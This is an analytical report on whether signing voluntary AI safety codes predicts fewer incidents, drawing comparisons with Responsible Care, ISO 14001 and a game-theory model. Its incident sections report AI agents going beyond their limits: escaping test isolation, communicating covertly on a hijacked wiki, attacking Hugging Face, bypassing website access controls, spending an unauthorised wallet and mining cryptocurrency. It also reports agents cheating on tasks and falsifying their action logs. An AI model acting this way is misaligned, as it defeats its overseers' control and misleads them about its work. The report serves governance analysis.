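The incident records can't show whether signatories have fewer or less serious incidents. OpenAI, which signed all four Western codes, appears in them more than any other AI developer, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which signed none of the four, rarely appear. But OpenAI has far more users than most of its rivals, journalists write about it constantly, and in 2026 it began publishing its own failures, so its higher count isn't evidence that signing makes a company more dangerous.

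### What the records count

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of incident records, documents cases in which AI systems in real use caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide what goes in. According to Globaia, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

The OECD runs a much larger monitor, with more than 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026. It draws on news articles and uses AI to write the summaries, which causes errors. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German programming wiki and used it to swap messages. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) wrongly dates this to spring 2024. A second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the same case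 and merges it with the attack on Hugging Face, so a count of entries would include the wiki takeover twice.

Lawsuits are another source, but a company may later disprove the accusations in them. For example, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. A count of lawsuits also depends on which companies are worth suing.

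The developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Among cases since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI has the largest share (14%), followed by Meta (10%).

### Incidents by developer

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the titles of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. The table covers incidents 1471 to 1592, most of that batch. It counts titles that name a chatbot, model or agent from a leading developer, and leaves out self-driving cars and other specialised systems. One incident involved both Gemini and Grok and appears under both companies.

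| Developer | Seoul / EU code | Happened in 2025 | Happened in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| xAI | Seoul, EU safety chapter | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | Both | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | Seoul only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | Seoul only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

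OpenAI's lead comes entirely from 2025 events that the editors added months later. Counting only events from 2026 puts xAI first. Atherton, who edits the database, warns against comparing companies this way. The batch has a large cluster from Kosovo, for instance, because he chose to work backwards through that country's local news. An equally careful search of Chinese-language news might find more cases involving DeepSeek and Alibaba.

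Dividing incidents by users would also change the order. OpenAI has 2.2 times as many incidents as xAI in this batch, but ChatGPT has many times as many users as Grok, so xAI has the higher rate. Google's rate is probably still lower than OpenAI's, since ChatGPT would need almost four times as many users as Gemini for their rates to be equal. Anthropic has only one incident, which is too few for a meaningful rate. Dividing by the number of models each company released makes less sense, because most of these incidents arose from people using a chatbot, and the chances for harm increase with the number of users even if the number of models stays the same.

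Severity is even harder to compare. Eight of OpenAI's eleven cases concern violence, threats or self-harm, including a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan. Anthropic's only case is about made-up quotations in a court filing. An American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, one of the deadliest events in the batch, isn't counted under any company, and its title mentions only a "purportedly AI-enabled targeting system". The Future of Life Institute cites reports linking Anthropic to the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. The table may therefore understate how serious Anthropic's incidents were.

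### Companies that report on themselves

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much incident counts depend on disclosure. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' wishes. METR found 18 of these in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher mostly because it publishes more. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

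McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies have good reason not to give an honest account of how a product hurt someone, because opposing lawyers could use it against them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies would contribute to a shared record, and says that eight years later this has not happened as hoped. A code that persuaded companies to report more incidents would therefore make its signatories look worse in all of these sources, even if it made them safer.

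### The OpenAI agent incidents

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are the most serious known failures of control at a signatory. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

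These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. It seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

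OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders write this. The three investigators spent six days at its offices, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public, and the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

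OpenAI then set up a page for disclosing other cases. On 17 September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. By 16 October the page had 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. Both models' written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical or allowed, but they went ahead.

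Nineteen is probably well short of the total. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, in a complaint filed on 16 November, California says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may rest on different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything. But California accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment.

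OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI lab has found. That may be true, but no one can check it, because few other labs have published a comparable list. The claims Smalley describes rest on state law about unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on any code OpenAI had signed.

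### Do signatories report incidents sooner?

None of the five main codes sets a deadline for telling the public about incidents, so a signatory could follow all of them and still not disclose an incident publicly for months. The White House and Seoul texts commit companies to share information about risks but set no timetable for reporting incidents. The EU code requires incident reports within days, but these go to the AI Office and national authorities.

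OpenAI's record shows how long that can take:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From 24 May | 5 September, to the public | 15 weeks |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September, to the Australian government | About three months |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | Mid-October, to the public | Almost 16 weeks |
| Automated grader that tried to file false reports | 6 October | By 16 October, to the public | Ten days at most |

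These delays reflect failures of both monitoring and reporting. In mid-October, OpenAI published four incidents from June together. It had learned of three of them only in August or September, including the wallet case, which it discovered in September. Those late discoveries were a failure of monitoring more than of reporting. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

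OpenAI failed to disclose that agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. It acknowledged the episode only after outside researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages and published their findings, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

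According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki an instance of misalignment like others it had already shared, and that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such things. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines, but conceded that the wiki fitted none of the code's categories cleanly, since no one had shown a security breach or measurable harm. That gap partly supports OpenAI's explanation, but it is still hard to see why a company would need a standard before telling a website's owner that thousands of its agents were using the site.

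Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki case in Europe. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission said in September it had received an incident report on the case, but would not say when. Euractiv found that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Perhaps OpenAI sent the information outside the formal procedure. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet.

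The Medicare case was worse in one respect, because the victim was a government. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is not in the EU, so the EU code gave it no right to be notified promptly.

The grader case is the only encouraging one in the table. It suggests that OpenAI can publish within days once it has a procedure, although one quick disclosure doesn't establish a trend. The scandal also did more to bring about that procedure than signing the EU code did. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after outsiders exposed the wiki, more than a year after it signed the code.

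It is unclear whether other companies report incidents any faster. Comparing them requires the date of each incident, the date the company noticed it and the date it told someone, and hardly any developer publishes all three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* at least has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents.

### Grok and the 2024 pledges on sexual images

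The Grok case looks at first like the best evidence in favour of signing. Around New Year 2026, users of X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Two voluntary pledges from 2024 had dealt with this very problem, and xAI had signed neither:

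| Pledge | What AI companies promised | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design, organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human (April 2024) | To keep child sexual abuse material out of training data, and to test models for their ability to produce it | Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI |
| White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse (September 2024) | To source training data responsibly and, for all but Common Crawl, to test models against producing such images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |

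xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code, but those concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A company can sign two safety codes and have no specific promise about the harm it is most likely to cause.

No signatory's chatbot is known to have done this on anything like the same scale. But *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Google had signed the first pledge, and OpenAI had signed both.

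The difference in scale is probably real, but some of it comes from what outsiders can see. Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, where researchers could collect a sample. Nobody can do that with images made in private chats. The incident records have a similar bias. Atherton told TIME that when scams spread on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but don't mention the tool that made the fake. Grok is built into the platform where its images spread, so it is clear whose tool made them. Of the eight incidents about sexual images in the earlier table, only two have titles that name an AI product, and both name Grok.

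One of those two involves users who asked Grok in late January to uncover the faces of women and children in the Epstein files, about two weeks after X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. This was a different kind of abuse, but it suggests that xAI was blocking particular requests after complaints rather than testing for the whole class of them in advance, as the signatories had promised to do.

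Even so, the pledges may have had little to do with the difference. xAI had launched a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025 and sold Grok as less restricted than its rivals. A company with that strategy is less likely to sign a pledge against sexual deepfakes and more likely to release a model that generates them, which is a selection effect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had banned this kind of content in their usage rules before 2024. Signing might have forced xAI to run the tests before launch, but it is unclear whether anyone asked the company to join.

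### Incidents at companies outside the Western codes

Alibaba also had an agent incident, on a much smaller scale than OpenAI's. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers linked to the company, reports that during training an agent called ROME used their computers to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, without being asked to do either. The company's cloud firewall flagged the activity, and the researchers at first took it for an ordinary security problem.

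At both Alibaba and OpenAI, an agent did something unauthorised during training or testing, and the people running it were slow to understand what they were seeing. Alibaba has signed only the Chinese commitments, while OpenAI has signed all the commitments except those. The failure seems to result from training persistent agents with weak monitoring, regardless of what the company has signed.

Alibaba's researchers also volunteered the information, without any Western code requiring it. But they put it in a paper about training agents, where a regulator would be unlikely to look, and did not give the dates needed to work out how quickly they disclosed it.

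DeepSeek's best-known lapse was leaving a database containing chat histories and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. The security company Wiz found it in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. A month earlier, DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments, which include promises to protect user data and to test infrastructure for security holes. A month is too short to judge whether the code works, but signing clearly didn't mean that DeepSeek already had basic security under control.

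## What happened when other industries adopted voluntary codes?

Companies that joined voluntary environmental codes often improved no faster than companies that stayed out. This was true of American chemical companies in the 1990s and of American power companies as a group. Factories certified under ISO 14001, a standard that relies on outside auditors, did somewhat better than other factories, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on a statistical model.

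These programmes are much easier to study than AI codes because they had dozens or hundreds of members, and the government held pollution records on both members and non-members. Researchers could therefore compare pollution between the two groups, sometimes using records from before the code existed.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. One of these was the "ongoing reduction" of waste, but the code set no target, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had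 never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register where factories must report the toxic chemicals they emit. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected from a factory of its size in the same branch of the industry.

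Large companies, well-known companies, and companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This last pattern is the opposite of the selection effect in AI, where the companies that sign most codes seem to have been more careful to begin with.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not when King and Lenox used fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time and so remove any lasting differences between companies. This method can estimate the code's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The results therefore don't show that the code did harm, but they show no sign of a benefit either.

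King and Lenox also compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed after the code began, as in the difference-in-differences method. From 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had in the late 1980s, while members sped up by less than two points. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the total alone might have made Responsible Care look like a great success.

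One possible explanation is that the code helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, from 1988 to 2001. To deal with selection, they used instrumental variables, factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing how much that plant pollutes.

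Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out roughly four years of reductions.

That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Members appeared to pollute about 20% more before the correction for selection, and 3% to 5% more after it. Most of the apparent harm in the draft therefore came from dirtier companies choosing to join.

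The method also assumes that a company that learns to cut pollution at one plant doesn't use the same techniques at its others, which is questionable for a programme meant to spread good practice. Still, neither study found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average, and the draft's range allows for only a very small benefit.

### The Climate Challenge for power companies

The Climate Challenge was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. The industry hoped to prevent regulation, and the department said publicly that a good voluntary effort might make new laws unnecessary. Each company chose its own target, reported its own progress and could leave without penalty.

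*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied 132 large power companies. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary environmental agreement at or before a March 1995 ceremony with Vice President Al Gore, 21 joined later, and 49 did not join.

The researchers first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, based on factors such as its size, political pressure in its state and its earlier spending on pollution control. They then used these probabilities, instead of actual membership, to explain how much carbon dioxide each company emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. This is meant to keep hidden reasons for joining from biasing the result. It works only if some of the factors that predict joining, such as belonging to the trade association, don't directly affect emissions.

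Members as a whole did no better than non-members. Early joiners emitted significantly less, but late joiners did not. Before joining, late joiners had also spent less on pollution control than the companies that never joined, so many of them may have wanted a better reputation without paying to reduce their pollution.

The early joiners' advantage is too large to take literally. In the paper's example, an average early joiner's emissions would fall from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a drop of 70%. The paper calls this a 14.1% decrease, apparently because it averages the fall over five years. The model adjusts for fuel mix and pollution controls but not for each company's emissions before the programme, so early joiners could have been cleaner all along.

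The White House commitments show a similar split between early and late signatories, though only in scores for disclosure.

### ISO 14001 and its outside auditors

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001 in 1996. The standard requires a factory to review its environmental practices, plan improvements, decide who is responsible for them and have a way to correct problems, but it sets no limits on pollution. Factories can declare that they comply, but a certificate normally requires an outside audit and further audits each year to keep it. Setting up the system and paying for the first audit costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site, which would put off at least some companies that only wanted the publicity.

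*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Only 151 had a certificate by December 2001. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent in breach of clean air rules, according to government regulators.

Facilities chose whether to seek certification, so Potoski and Prakash first modelled that choice using each facility's earlier breaches, inspections, emissions, size and neighbourhood. They then estimated the effect of certification, allowing for hidden factors that might influence both joining and compliance. Certification reduced the share of time a facility spent in breach by about seven percentage points, or around 25 days a year.

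The paper's simple averages are much closer together, at 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.) Most of the estimated benefit comes from the statistical adjustments. These are reasonable because facilities with patchy records were more likely to seek a certificate than those that were always or never in compliance, so certified facilities might have done worse without one. The result also held in several other models. But some facilities may have received their certificates partway through the two years, and with only 151 certified facilities, the exact figure deserves little weight.

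*Covenants with weak swords*, a study of more than 3,000 American facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than the others did. The effect may not carry over to other countries, because *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that it depends on how strict a country's own environmental rules are.

### Cheap improvements at the UN Global Compact

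Companies can sign the UN Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, without an outside audit of their conduct. Berliner and Prakash (2015) compared American members and non-members, using several methods to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on costly and fundamental ones.

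This is the result that should worry supporters of AI codes most, because most AI ratings would reward the same pattern.

### What did the more successful programmes have in common?

The table compares the three programmes with the most detailed evidence.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Climate Challenge | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, for certified sites |
| Public data on conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
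| Expulsion or other penalty | Possible, never used | None | No clear penalty |
| Law | Fear of new rules | Fear of new rules | Existing rules, which regulators enforced |
| Effect on conduct | No benefit found | Early joiners only, at best | Modest improvement |

Outside audits are the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, and they plausibly mattered. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that audits helped stop facilities from shirking. But the researchers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked. The programmes also differed in many other ways, and the ISO study measured breaches of the law while the Responsible Care studies measured emissions.

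Responsible Care later made outside certification compulsory, in 2005, which created a possible test of the idea. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, this is very weak evidence about whether the audits helped.

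Public data evidently wasn't enough to make Responsible Care work, since anyone could look up a member's emissions. It may still be necessary, but studies are unlikely to show whether it is, because researchers can hardly evaluate a programme without such data and will nearly always study programmes that have it.

The evidence on whether voluntary codes need penalties such as expulsion is mixed. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, but ISO 14001 seems to have improved compliance without them. 33/50, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, seems to have done the same. According to Potoski and Prakash's summary of earlier research, companies' releases of the chemicals it targeted fell significantly after they joined. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a literature in which some researchers find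 voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others find them useless or worse.

The best case for penalties comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the government's nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

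A voluntary code can also fail under a threat of law. The Climate Challenge began under one, but its members as a group did no better than other companies. The threat may have worked on some of them, because early joiners came from states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental laws. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, a set of case studies from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, concludes that companies and regulators carry out negotiated agreements when the regulators can credibly commit to them. Regulators find it harder to make that commitment where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy.

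That fits a broader conclusion in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research. In effective programmes, campaign groups or a government that might regulate can put pressure on members from outside the industry, and third parties often check compliance.

### Do the AI codes have these features?

Only the EU code has both an outside check on conduct and a law behind it.

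| Code | Outside check on conduct | Public data that allows comparison | Penalty | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House (2023) | None | Model reports in no common format | None | The Biden administration promised to pursue one |
| Seoul | Up to the company | Safety frameworks in no common format | None | None |
| Chinese commitments | None | None | None | New rules are a realistic prospect |
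| Hiroshima reports | None; OECD staff check that answers are complete | Answers to the same questions | Removal from the public list | None |
| EU code | Independent evaluators and the AI Office | Little, since most documents are confidential | Fines under the AI Act | In force |

The White House and Seoul commitments most closely resemble the Climate Challenge. Companies set many of their own targets, report on themselves and face no penalty for falling short. Those that never published the framework they promised in Seoul are still signatories. The White House commitments also became less credible after the Biden administration left office.

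The Hiroshima process has the best format for comparing companies, because they all answer the same questions. But the answers resemble the unchecked self-assessments that chemical companies sent to their trade association.

The EU code looks much more promising, but mainly because of the AI Act, which also binds non-signatories. The code's requirement to give independent evaluators access to models is the part most like ISO 14001.

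ISO 14001 also gives some reason to think that safety frameworks can be more than paperwork. It regulates management systems, not pollution levels, yet it seems to have improved compliance with the law. But auditors visit certified factories to check whether the management system exists in practice, and few AI developers have accepted anything comparable. The closest is probably METR's work at Anthropic.

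Evidence from other industries suggests that the pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to use independent auditors or evaluators matters more than another promise to publish reports. Its effect will depend on whether the auditors can report problems to someone with the power to act on them.

### Where does the comparison with AI break down?

The biggest difference from AI is in the data. Factories reported their own toxic emissions, so those figures were not independent, but the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same units. For ISO 14001, government regulators decided which facilities were in breach. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

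AI is one of those industries. No public register shows how securely each developer stores its model weights, how long it tests a model or how often it overrules its safety staff. Researchers mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

The harms also differ in how often they occur. Factories pollute every day, which gives researchers regular data. King and Lenox chose not to measure performance by chemical accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a company. The AI codes mainly aim to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, so records of past disasters cannot show which developers are careful.

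Frontier AI has only a handful of companies, and they can watch one another closely. In this respect it looks more like nuclear power than chemicals, which should make self-regulation easier. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers are racing each other. The US nuclear regulator has also long had the power to close a plant, and no US regulator has a comparable long-standing power over AI developers.

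Governments could fix part of the data problem by requiring every large developer to report the same things, such as how many staff can access its model weights and how many serious incidents it has had. Outsiders could then compare signatories with non-signatories, as they did with chemical plants. Test results would be harder to use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

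## Why do companies sign, and what does a signature tell outsiders?

Outsiders can learn little about how careful a company is from its signature on most of these codes, because signing is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one. Companies also have reasons to sign that don't involve changing anything, such as staying on good terms with governments and making new laws look unnecessary.

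### When is a signature informative?

Economists often explain signalling with a university degree. An employer can't see which applicants are able. If able people find a hard degree much easier than others do, mostly able people will take it, and the employer learns something from the degree even if the course was useless. The employer would learn nothing from a degree that anyone could buy for $10, because everyone would buy one.

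For AI codes, let V be what a company gains when outsiders believe it is careful. A code separates careful companies from careless ones only if:

cost of signing for a careful company < V < cost of signing for a careless company

The burden of signing includes whatever the company has to do afterward, plus any penalty for not doing it. A heavy burden isn't enough to tell the two kinds of company apart, because if it is the same for both, and both gain the same from signing, either both will sign or neither will.

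Suppose that half of all developers are careful and that all the careful ones sign. If 90% of the careless ones sign too, a signature raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only 53%. If 20% of the careless ones sign, it raises the chance to 83%.

Outsiders can learn little about a company from its signature on the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute rated in July 2026 had signed, including the highest-rated (Anthropic) and the lowest-rated (Mistral). A company picked at random from the nine would have a 33% chance of being in the top three, compared with 43% for one picked from the seven signatories.

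Companies risked little by signing because breaking the promise had few consequences. Mistral and Z.ai never published the safety framework they had promised, and both are still signatories. Outsiders can learn more from whether a company published a framework than from whether it signed. The five rated companies with a framework average about 1.8 points out of 4, while Mistral and Z.ai average 0.6. This comparison is partly circular because the index that rates the companies also grades their frameworks.

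The Hiroshima reports look much more informative, since only the top three companies in the index filed one. A company that has risk assessment procedures can describe them in the questionnaire, while a company without any has to create some, admit it has none, or lie in a public document.

The OECD doesn't check whether the answers in a Hiroshima report are true, so lying is fairly safe. Much of what filing requires is staff time, which a large company can easily spare. A report could therefore reflect a big policy department as much as careful engineering. Company size can't fully explain who files, though, because Meta could afford to and hasn't.

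A promise to let outsiders inspect a company should distinguish careful companies from careless ones better than a promise to write something, because an inspector would find more problems at a careless company. This requires an inspector who is competent and free to publish.

### What do companies gain?

The European Commission makes the most explicit offer. Signatories of the EU code get more trust and probably fewer questions, and the Commission promises to send them any updates to the code for their consideration. This offer is attractive to a careful company, but it may be worth even more to a careless one, which has more to fear from questions. Rewards like this can therefore make a signature less informative.

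In the United States, the main benefit of signing is probably the government's goodwill. The administration has already held up releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes what has become a licensing system for AI models, under a framework that the government has not published. A company that doesn't know the rules for releasing its next model has an obvious reason to sign when the president invites it to.

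The companies may also want permission to cooperate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI developers could work together on safety. When President Trump signed a commitment under which the companies would meet regularly to set standards, they could plausibly take his signature as a hint that antitrust enforcers would leave them alone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

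Another motive is the hope of avoiding regulation. Duball describes the same White House commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on. The signatories and their allies disagree about its purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the job done. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start.

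The timing also suggests damage control. By the day of the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models getting out of test environments. That day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

None of this shows that the companies were insincere. A company that takes safety seriously would also want goodwill and good press, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from its signature.

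### A model of promises in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to work out when voluntary promises would change behaviour. The paper predates all the codes in this comparison.

In the model, two companies race through W steps of development to win a prize B. Each company is either safe or unsafe throughout. A safe company pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. In each round, the companies split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. If they finish together, they share the prize. But an unsafe company that finishes has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

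A company's average payoff per round is then:

- both safe: B/2W + b/2 − c
- safe against an unsafe rival: b/(s + 1) − c
- unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1))
- both unsafe: (1 − p) × (sB/2W + b/2)

The paper's main settings are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With a 60% risk of disaster, the payoffs come to:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
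| **Company is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Company is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

A company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each earns 31, compared with 51 if both are safe.

This dilemma arises only when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% and 78% here, and promises are most useful in that range. Below that range, two unsafe companies earn more than two safe ones. Above it, safety spreads without any help through a population of companies that copy whoever is doing well.

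Han and colleagues then let the two companies agree in advance to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only companies that break it face a penalty. There are five strategies:

- sign, and be safe if the other company signs too;
- do the same, but also punish a partner that cheats;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and be openly unsafe;
- refuse to sign and be safe anyway.

In the strong version, the penalty cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it falls behind a safe rival. A company that does the punishing itself also slows down. If punishing slows it by 0.3, it moves at 0.7 and still beats the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops, and some cheats survive.

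When companies can punish cheats at little loss to themselves, the results are good at every level of risk. Openly unsafe companies dominate when the risk is low, companies that sign and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma range, and companies that are safe without signing do best at higher risks. An outside institution that punishes cheats produces similar results. If it cuts a cheat's speed by only 0.5, however, the agreements work less well in the dilemma range, because the cheat still keeps pace with a safe rival and avoids the cost of safety.

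Without a penalty, signing is useless. A company that signs and cheats gets the 61 in the table, and its honest partner gets 0.6.

Companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments are in roughly that position, since the only penalty for breaking them is some bad press. The fines behind the EU code also apply to non-signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax their own rules if a rival is careless. These clauses are not unreasonable in themselves, because in the model, being safe only towards partners who have promised the same is part of a winning strategy. But the real codes have no way to slow the careless rival down.

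The model also assumes that companies always find out when a partner has cheated, whereas real developers often can't tell how careful their rivals are. A second assumption is that a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that unsafe development is best for everyone when the risk is low, but by "everyone" they mean the developers. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range of risks worth taking would be much smaller.

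### The pledges of autumn 2026

Companies signed three new pledges between late September and early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three.

| | White House Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
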